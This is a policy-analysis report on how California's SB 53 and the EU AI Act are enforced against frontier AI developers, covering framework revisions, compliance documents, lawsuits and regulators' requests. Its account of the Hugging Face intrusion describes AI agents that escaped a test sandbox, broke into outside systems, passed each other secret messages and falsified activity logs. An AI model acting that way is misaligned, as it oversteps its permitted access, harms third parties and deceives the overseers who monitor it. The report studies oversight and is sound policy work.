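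By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers seem to have mentioned the subject of a change about equally often in both cases, but to have described the change less clearly when they were weakening a promise.

Zhu thinks this pattern fits decoupling, since an organisation that wants to look responsible will describe what it adds and say less about what it loosens. The study makes no accusation of concealment, and changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about the new parts. It also compares only documents, so it cannot show whether anyone's work changed.

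A company can drop a major promise without changing its current practice, as Anthropic did in its February 2026 revision. The company removed its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, and explained its reasons at length. But it did not lower any safeguard already in use, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. They also point out that the commitment had an escape clause, which let the company relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. If they are right, the old promise was partly symbolic. Removing it would affect practice only if Anthropic built a model that it could not make safe enough and would otherwise have held back.

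#### Before and after California's law

SB 53, which requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, took effect on 1 January 2026. Looking only at revisions for which the developer published an account, 60% of material changes were silent by the strict measure in the three revisions before that date (92 of 153), and 67% were silent in the five after it (160 of 239).

This comparison doesn't show that the law failed or made things worse. The 392 changes are not independent, because each company explained all the changes in a revision in the same account. The comparison is therefore between three revisions before the law and five after it, from a different mix of companies. OpenAI appears only before the law, while Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver appear only after it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear on both sides. Anthropic's rate rose from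 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

The law also requires a justification but not a list of changes, so a company could comply fully without announcing most of its changes. Zhu therefore makes no causal claim and notes only that unannounced changes did not become less common when the duty began.

#### Language models as coders

Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped with the first round of classification. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked the rest. Claude models also did all the repeat coding to test whether the results were reliable. No human other than Zhu classified the changes independently.

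The models' classifications closely matched the final ones on whether a change was material, but matched less closely on whether the developer had announced it. Two newer Claude models scored about 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Models from one family may also make the same mistakes, and the documents these models assessed included their own maker's frameworks.

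When Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu reclassified many changes from silent to partly announced. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that developers left many changes unclear, but much less confident about how many they failed to mention at all. The obvious next check would be to have several people classify a sample without seeing the existing answers.

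### One document for the law and another for the company

Anthropic's February revision also complicates the before-and-after comparison because it changed a different document from the one Anthropic wrote for SB 53. In December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply. The company's older Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, would remain its "voluntary safety policy". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still calls the policy voluntary in its opening line.

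OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that its older Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law. The new *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy "baseline legal requirements". It serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the one it maintains under the EU code of practice. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to it.

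These documents are good evidence that the laws changed what companies publish. Zhu points out that Anthropic copied California's 30-day rule for publishing changes almost word for word. The documents are much weaker evidence that the laws changed what companies do. Anthropic wrote that much of its compliance framework "reflects an evolution of practices we've followed for years", and that SB 53 formalises what responsible developers already do voluntarily.

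#### The case for legal clarity

When a company keeps its legal compliance document separate from its voluntary safety framework, a regulator can see exactly which promises the company accepts as legally binding. The compliance document can also use the law's own definitions. OpenAI explains that its voluntary framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the law's computing thresholds. If one document had to serve both purposes, lawyers would have reason to remove anything experimental or ambitious from it. With two documents, a company can try a stricter safeguard without risking a lawsuit if it doesn't work.

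The document a company writes to comply with the law can also cover more than its voluntary policy. Anthropic's voluntary policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks or mentions cyber operations, according to Williams and Freund, but its compliance framework covers all three. The laws may be preserving these commitments after the company dropped them from its own policy.

#### The case that it lowers the binding floor

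The less generous reading is that companies have moved their more demanding promises into voluntary policies that the law doesn't enforce. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its "frontier AI framework". If that means only the compliance document, a company could ignore its voluntary policy without violating that part of the law, although it might still face claims that it misled people. The SaferAI researchers scored Anthropic's voluntary policy instead of its compliance document because the voluntary policy was "more comprehensive".

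OpenAI's compliance document is firm in places. It says the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above "acceptable" levels until it has reduced that risk. But OpenAI relies on a "holistic judgment" to determine whether a model has reached a risk threshold, and it promises only that it "may" seek advice from outside experts. An attorney general would struggle to prove that OpenAI had broken either commitment.

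One of Anthropic's promises is vaguer in its binding compliance framework than it was in its voluntary policy. The policy once described plans for security audits, which the company expected to include testing by "industry-renowned" experts. Zhu found that this passage was gone by February 2026, and that its closest remaining equivalent was a sentence in the compliance framework about controls that are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". California may be able to enforce that sentence, but it requires much less than the original passage described.

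Binding documents can also change. Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog, which records that the company revised one of the thresholds in July 2026 to match its voluntary policy. But when Zhu looked for the three earlier versions, Anthropic had removed them from the site that hosts the document, so readers cannot check the changelog against the old text.

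The two readings are compatible. Companies probably split their documents for ordinary legal reasons, and the split still leaves them legally bound to less than they promise elsewhere. Before SB 53, though, no California statute bound them to any framework, so even a low legal minimum adds something. That minimum would do harm if companies began to treat it as enough and let their voluntary policies weaken towards it.

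Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying it was aligning the schedule "with regulatory obligations". The EU code requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least once a year, so Microsoft may have relaxed its promise because the law required less. Its staff may still hold the discussion twice a year, but nobody outside the company can tell.

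## Following enforcement in California

Outsiders can rarely check whether a developer keeps its promises, but they can see much of what officials do about it. They can look for complaints, investigations and penalties, the staff and money assigned to enforcement, and the reports that officials receive. For each action, they need to check which law officials relied on. If an attorney general sues an AI company under a decades-old consumer law, the suit may substantially change the company's conduct, but it isn't evidence that the new AI law works.

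As of early December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, the public record contains no penalty under it. A secret penalty is unlikely, because the attorney general has to sue to obtain one. The lack of penalties means little by itself, because companies may have complied or may have broken the law without anyone noticing. The attorney general may still be investigating, or may have preferred to use a different law.

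### Staff and reports

To enforce SB 53, Attorney General Rob Bonta needs people who understand AI. Hirst and Hossain reported in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". That plan is a good sign, but a filled post or funding in the state budget would be a better one.

Incident reports go to a different body, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Developers file them confidentially, along with summaries of the risks from models used internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Johnson (2025) reported for the news site CalMatters that the office will publish its first summary of the reports in 2027, without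 naming the models involved.

Until then, the public can't tell how many reports the office has received, if any. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. If the office has received no reports, there may have been no reportable incidents, or companies may have missed incidents or wrongly decided that the definition didn't apply. Researchers who counted hiring audits in New York met the same problem of null compliance.

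### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53 about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was in effect treating the model as able to help someone do significant damage by hacking.

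The framework calls for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. If so, OpenAI violated its own framework, which SB 53 prohibits.

OpenAI replied that it hadn't needed those safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the company's position that the safeguards apply only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model.

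On the Midas Project's reading, the attorney general would only have to show that the safeguards were missing, because OpenAI rated the model "high".

On OpenAI's reading, he would also have to show that the model could act alone for long periods. OpenAI said it couldn't, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. So even if OpenAI was right about what its promise meant, whether it had kept the promise depended on a measurement that it had chosen and considered imperfect.

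OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. Its timing is harder to defend, because a company that explains an ambiguous promise on the day it releases a model can choose whichever meaning lets the release go ahead. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule beforehand. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

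The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty is known to have followed. The dispute therefore left open whether a court would accept a company's interpretation of an unclear promise. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. But a safety framework isn't a contract, and courts may be reluctant to penalise a company over wording with two reasonable readings.

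Anyone making a similar accusation today would first have to find the missing safeguard in the separate compliance document that OpenAI published in May.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models, including one it hadn't released, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from doing this and was relying on a closed test environment to contain them. AI agents running on these models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test.

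About 700 agents took part in an attack that lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They gained access to five customer datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own testing.

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and later let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Much of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from their report, but OpenAI limited its scope. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded, as Mission Local reported.

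### Why SB 53 did not require a report

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. As enacted, SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and only the last is open to much dispute.

| Kind of incident | The July intrusion |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals model weights without permission, causing death or bodily injury | No known injury |
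| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Far below the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody is known to have been hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

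The fourth kind doesn't require injury, but it excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the test OpenAI was running as such an evaluation.

That goes further than the text. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, but METR found that the agents also left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. One could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because OpenAI wasn't trying to elicit that deception. The state could answer that deceiving monitors is part of hacking, or that cheating on a test doesn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow's conclusion is therefore easy to defend for the first three kinds of incident but less certain for the fourth.

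The injury requirement was deliberate. Late amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million (California Assembly, 2025). After the hack, the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow scope, telling Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

There is a reasonable case for limiting which incidents must be reported, since an office that receives every minor security problem may miss the serious ones. But a limit based on injury is poorly suited to learning about danger early, because whether an escaped agent injures anyone may depend on which company's computers it happens to reach. An agent that broke into a hospital's systems might hurt someone, while the same agent might only copy files if it broke into a software company's. California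 would require a report of the first incident but probably not the second, even though both reveal the same failure to control a model.

### Letters, a subpoena and a lawsuit

Officials could still use other laws, and most of the public action after the intrusion relied on laws that weren't specific to frontier AI or didn't depend on SB 53.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Attorneys general of 15 other states write to OpenAI | Consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, among others |
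| September | Bonta announces a formal investigation | Possible breaches of California law |
| 30 September | Bonta serves a subpoena on OpenAI | The same investigation |
| 16 November | Bonta sues OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law |

The letter came from 15 states, including Iowa, Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the other signatories told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records and not to punish whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that it could do so safely. The letter couldn't by itself force OpenAI to stop the tests, but destroying the records could have led to sanctions in a later lawsuit. None of the states had a law like SB 53, but they still threatened action within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure.

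Bonta moved more slowly but had more power over OpenAI. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) described a formal investigation into the intrusion and wider monitoring of the industry's "compliance with California laws", which could include SB 53 as well as much older statutes. SB 53 created no inspection power, so the subpoena presumably rested on the office's general authority to investigate.

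In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball quoted Bonta as saying that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks during testing as well as after release. By then OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models, so the subpoena could reach well beyond Hugging Face.

#### What the state alleges

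In his lawsuit, California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and of misleading the public about its precautions. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta, which is firmer evidence of staffing than a plan to hire.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

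OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

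The figure of 80 matters for judging SB 53 even if the state loses. Officials obtained it by investigating, and a company that counted 80 losses of control but no injuries could have decided it had nothing to report under the law's third category.

#### Why use an older law

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Breaking another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. If any of those policies are part of its framework under SB 53, the same facts might support a claim under that law too.

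The older law has some practical advantages for Bonta. He doesn't have to show that the intrusion fits the definition of a critical safety incident, and he can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the alleged violations. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

The older law allows fines of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit could owe up to $400,000 between them, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it instead counted a violation for each customer OpenAI had misled, and there were 100,000 of them, each entity could owe up to $250 million.

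Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofit groups filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies. They too relied on the older law. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so outside groups have to sue under other laws.

A record of SB 53's enforcement should list Bonta's suit separately, because the suit's two main legal bases existed before SB 53. Bonta could probably have brought much the same case if Newsom had vetoed the bill. The suit is still a serious action by the official responsible for enforcing SB 53, and it shows that he is willing to confront a large developer.

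### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August, a month after disclosing the intrusion, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill the year before and supported it only after Newsom signed it. Now it wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

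OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but, read literally, not break-ins by agents to only OpenAI's own systems, which the state says also happened. The proposed cybersecurity rules would address internal break-ins, but a duty to prevent them doesn't ensure that the government learns about those that still happen.

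OpenAI said it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". It also described a strategy it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard while Congress remains deadlocked. Both reasons are plausible, since OpenAI had just seen its own models attack another company, and a company that operates nationwide would rather follow one set of rules than a different set in each state.

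Critics suspected that OpenAI also wanted to burden its competitors. It said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a company that already bears those costs benefits if its rivals have to bear them too. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, argued that the rules could form a regulatory "moat" around established developers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that OpenAI had itself warned Newsom in 2025 that early-stage companies often couldn't absorb compliance costs.

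SB 53's revenue threshold weakens the moat argument. It exempts most start-ups from the law's heavier duties, so the new rules wouldn't apply to them unless legislators extended the rules further. Kimura's argument assumes that legislators eventually would. Until then, the rules would mainly affect large rivals that can afford to comply. Kimura also allowed that the safeguards might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI.

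Others thought that OpenAI was trying to repair its reputation, because asking for regulation could present its unreleased models as impressively powerful and the company as responsible for restraining them. Calvin found the company's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny", but he welcomed the request because many policymakers still didn't realise that a model could be dangerous before its release. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that some of the companies now asking for rules had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

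Readers can judge the proposal without knowing OpenAI's motives. Those motives would be easier to judge if OpenAI also supported rules that burden it more than its rivals. For example, it could support a duty to tell the state about past losses of control, which would cover all 80 of its incidents.

### Whether SB 53 failed its first test

SB 53 arguably failed in its first year. A frontier developer lost control of its models, they attacked another company, and the law didn't require anyone to tell the state. It also didn't cover the incidents that Anthropic and Meta then disclosed. The public learned about these events largely because the companies chose to disclose them, and outside investigators saw only what OpenAI let them see.

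Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the intrusion. Calvin argued that it would have allowed California to start setting up mandatory audits and requiring measures against losses of control. They may be right about coverage, but it is much less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack, because an annual audit could easily have missed a weakness in one test environment. Wiener was also running for Congress as an early champion of AI safety, and in July he had told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong.

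Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, gives a fuller version of this defence. Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma for legislators. If they regulate too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, the public may be exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence that legislators can use to write later rules. On this view, no one should have expected the first version to define every dangerous incident correctly, and if officials discover a gap in the first year, they can fix it in the second.

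Singer and colleagues call the law "a critical first step." They write that California needs to ensure that the government receives sufficient information about serious incidents, build its capacity to evaluate models, and plan for AI systems that could automate AI research. Some of them have a stake in the approach. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the working group that first proposed it for California and now works at Anthropic, and Michael Chen has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which has to make the reporting system work.

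Their defence is a good argument for having a law like SB 53, but the Hugging Face case is poor evidence that this one worked as they describe. A law for gathering evidence should give officials information they wouldn't otherwise have. Here, the known information came from Hugging Face, from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures and the investigators it invited, and later from Bonta's investigation. The intrusion revealed the gap in SB 53, but it didn't come to light through the law's reporting system.

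SB 53 may have helped a little at the August hearing, where an official had to explain why the incident fell below the threshold. The explanation gave legislators a specific definition to amend. But without the law, they could have held the same hearing and learned that developers had no duty to report such incidents.

The state may also have evidence that the public can't see, because OpenAI's summaries of the risks from its internal models are confidential. If OpenAI reported in them that its agents were escaping from tests, the state may have known more than it has said, and the evidence-gathering defence would be much stronger. If OpenAI left this out, officials would have good reason to demand fuller summaries.

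The public evidence suggests that the reporting duty failed in this case because legislators had defined incidents too narrowly, and OpenAI may not have broken it. No court has tested the separate duty to follow a published framework. The Midas Project's accusation offered one opportunity to do so, and Bonta's claim that OpenAI ignored its own policies may offer another. If Bonta can prove that claim, he will have to decide whether to seek SB 53's penalties.

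## Following enforcement in the European Union

California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI did report it to regulators in the European Union. The EU's AI Act has a short enforcement record because the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. By early December, the Commission had sent these developers several rounds of questions, but had announced no formal investigation under the rules for general-purpose models and no fine.

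### How the AI Office supervises developers

The Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). By contrast, the EU leaves the enforcement of much of its data protection law to 27 national authorities, and critics say some of them lack money and apply the rules inconsistently. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) expects a single enforcer to avoid those problems.

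But the office is small. The Next Web counted 36 people in the responsible unit just before the new powers began. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a *New York Times* figure of about 40 people in the office's AI safety unit in September. The advocacy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office and can help it evaluate models.

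Businesses that build products on a model can't complain about its developer anonymously. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) offers confidentiality but requires names and contact details. Even with confidentiality, a small company that depends on one developer's model may hesitate to complain.

Most leading developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, have signed the EU's code of practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta was the most prominent company to sign none of it. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more, so signing benefits even a company that plans to change nothing.

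The code asks for changes inside the companies that sign it. Those that develop the riskiest models must make particular people responsible for overseeing risks, managing them, monitoring them and checking that the controls work. They must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power, but outsiders usually can't verify whether they do. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist for dividing up these responsibilities, the part of the commitment that most needed clarification.

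During the year without fines, the AI Office relied on what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials discuss with a developer how it assesses and reduces risks. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these talks as the office's preferred first tool, even after August 2026. The Commission says it received information from developers and used the talks to improve their practices, but it doesn't name any practice that changed.

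*EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported a less flattering account from an official in March 2026. The official said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming, but larger ones had hesitated to share information, including the mandatory summary of their training data. OpenAI's first summaries fit that account, since they were dated days before fines became possible. Cooperation alone seems to have worked poorly for the training-data summary, the duty that outsiders could most easily check.

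### The record since August 2026

| Date in 2026 | Step | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | First formal requests for information | More than 30, unnamed |
| By 9 October | Requests about agents that attacked outside organisations | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| November | Reports of further questions about these incidents | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations | OpenAI and Anthropic |

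*EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*, from Global Relay, reports that the August requests covered security and copyright. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Receiving a request is not evidence of a breach. Christoph had argued in May that the office should question companies routinely to find gaps before they became accepted practice. This round of more than 30 requests looks like that kind of check.

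The October requests were more pointed. They concerned OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office wrote to the companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. If so, officials had read those documents closely enough to judge them, which is better evidence of supervision than a questionnaire sent to everyone.

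By November, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

A formal investigation could open in December or slip to January, Bloomberg's sources said. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a Commission spokesperson's reply that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

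The Commission's public statements have been bolder than its actions so far. In September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that officials could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission's three main powers are to request information, evaluate models and demand changes. As far as is publicly known, it has used only the first. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

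Four months without a fine is still weak evidence that the law is symbolic. The implementing rules give developers rights of defence and access to the case file, as the law firm Sorainen explains, so a careful case takes time. Fines were also slow to come under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. Duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. An AI Act investigation opened this winter would be about as fast as the one against X.

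In January 2026 the Commission began investigating X under the Digital Services Act over sexualised images made with its AI tool Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). This case doesn't belong in a record of AI Act enforcement because the Commission used a different law.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Lawyers disagree about whether this requirement covered the attack on Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the incident was reportable, but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026)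 doubts in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act required OpenAI to report even this incident.

OpenAI's decision to report doesn't settle the question. The Commission says filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a cautious company might file one without believing it has to.

Much of the wider argument about the Act's reach is about whether it covers testing. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, and the Act exempts research and, generally, testing before a model's release. Bloomberg's sources said such an incident could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Other legal experts questioned whether the Act reaches that far, and no court has decided.

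Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a model that OpenAI had not released. Whether a model has been released could affect whether the Act covers it. Suppose agents built by Tarn, the invented developer, escape from two identical tests and copy the same files from the same hospital. In the first test, they run on a model that Tarn already sells in Europe, so Tarn would find it hard to deny that the Act covers the model. In the second, they run only on a model due for release in two months, and Tarn could argue that the exemption applies. If Tarn is right, the AI Office might never hear about the second escape, even though the newer model is probably more capable.

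A duty to report also doesn't ensure that officials learn enough about an incident, or learn of it before the public does. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out about the intrusion from a company blog post. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* confirms that OpenAI notified the EU, but notes that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation. The AI Office therefore has to rely on the company's account unless it uses its own powers to check.

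The EU's reporting duty still did better than California's in this case. EU officials received a report and asked follow-up questions. California's law hadn't required a report, and state officials explained why. How much the report added is unclear, because OpenAI also disclosed the intrusion publicly.

### Whether postponement makes a law symbolic

The Act's high-risk rules cover AI systems used for sensitive purposes, such as choosing whom to hire. They bind the companies that build or use those systems, and many of those companies don't train AI models themselves. Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, and legislators then moved the start to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. Legislators left the duties for general-purpose models in place.

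There is a good case that this delay makes the high-risk rules symbolic, at least for now. Legislators took credit for the Act in 2024, but nobody can breach these rules until 40 months after it entered into force. The *New York Times* reported that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, which suggests that economic pressure can move a deadline. Companies that prepared early spent money that their rivals saved by waiting, so they may wait next time. Most EU governments also missed the August 2025 deadline to tell the Commission which authority would be its contact point for enforcement, and by March 2026 only eight had done so.

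Defenders of the delay can reply that the rules weren't ready to enforce. The Commission had tied its original proposal to whether technical standards, and the bodies that would check systems against them, were ready. Without those, companies would have had to guess what the law required, and officials might have struggled to prove a breach. The US rules on hazardous air pollutants had a similar problem. Delaying a duty until there is a clear standard could change what developers do more than imposing it earlier without one.

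The Commission is also still preparing for enforcement. In November 2026 it published a draft template for the assessments that some users of high-risk systems must make of how those systems affect people's fundamental rights. It asked for comments by January and for organisations willing to test the template. The Omnibus even added bans, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. A legislature that wanted only to appear to regulate would have had less reason to add these bans, although they are also popular.

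The second argument is stronger for a single delay with fixed dates. The general-purpose rules also had a waiting period, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after that period ended. But the same justification would be much less convincing for a second delay. If the standards are ready in 2027 and legislators postpone the rules again, they probably don't want to enforce them.

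### Mentions of the Act on Hugging Face

Researchers can also use Hugging Face to look beyond the largest developers, because millions of people and companies share models, datasets and small applications there. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched the site for explicit references to the Act in repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible. They looked at repository cards (the pages on which owners describe what they have shared), discussions, and the short notes attached to commits (saved changes).

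Two people classified each match separately and agreed on 96% of them before settling their differences. They kept 1,567 records and discarded more than half the matches, mostly because the search term "AIA" is also the code for a language called Arosi.

| Type of record | Number searched | Mentions of the Act | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository cards | About 4.2 million | 1,394 | 0.033% |
| Discussions | About 1 million | 41 | 0.004% |
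| Commits | About 73 million | 132 | 0.0002% |

About 81% of the cards that mentioned the Act included a claim about compliance or responsibility. Some owners wrote that their model complied, while others wrote that users were responsible for complying. These statements were often only a sentence or two long and mostly concerned who was responsible rather than how anyone would comply. In nine cards, the owners claimed that some or all of the Act didn't apply. One of these owners relied on a computing threshold that appears in the Commission's non-binding guidelines but not in the Act's definition.

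Users had reported alleged violations in 15 discussions, but one person had started ten of them, and other users had reported that person for spam in three. This is little evidence that the community polices compliance with the law.

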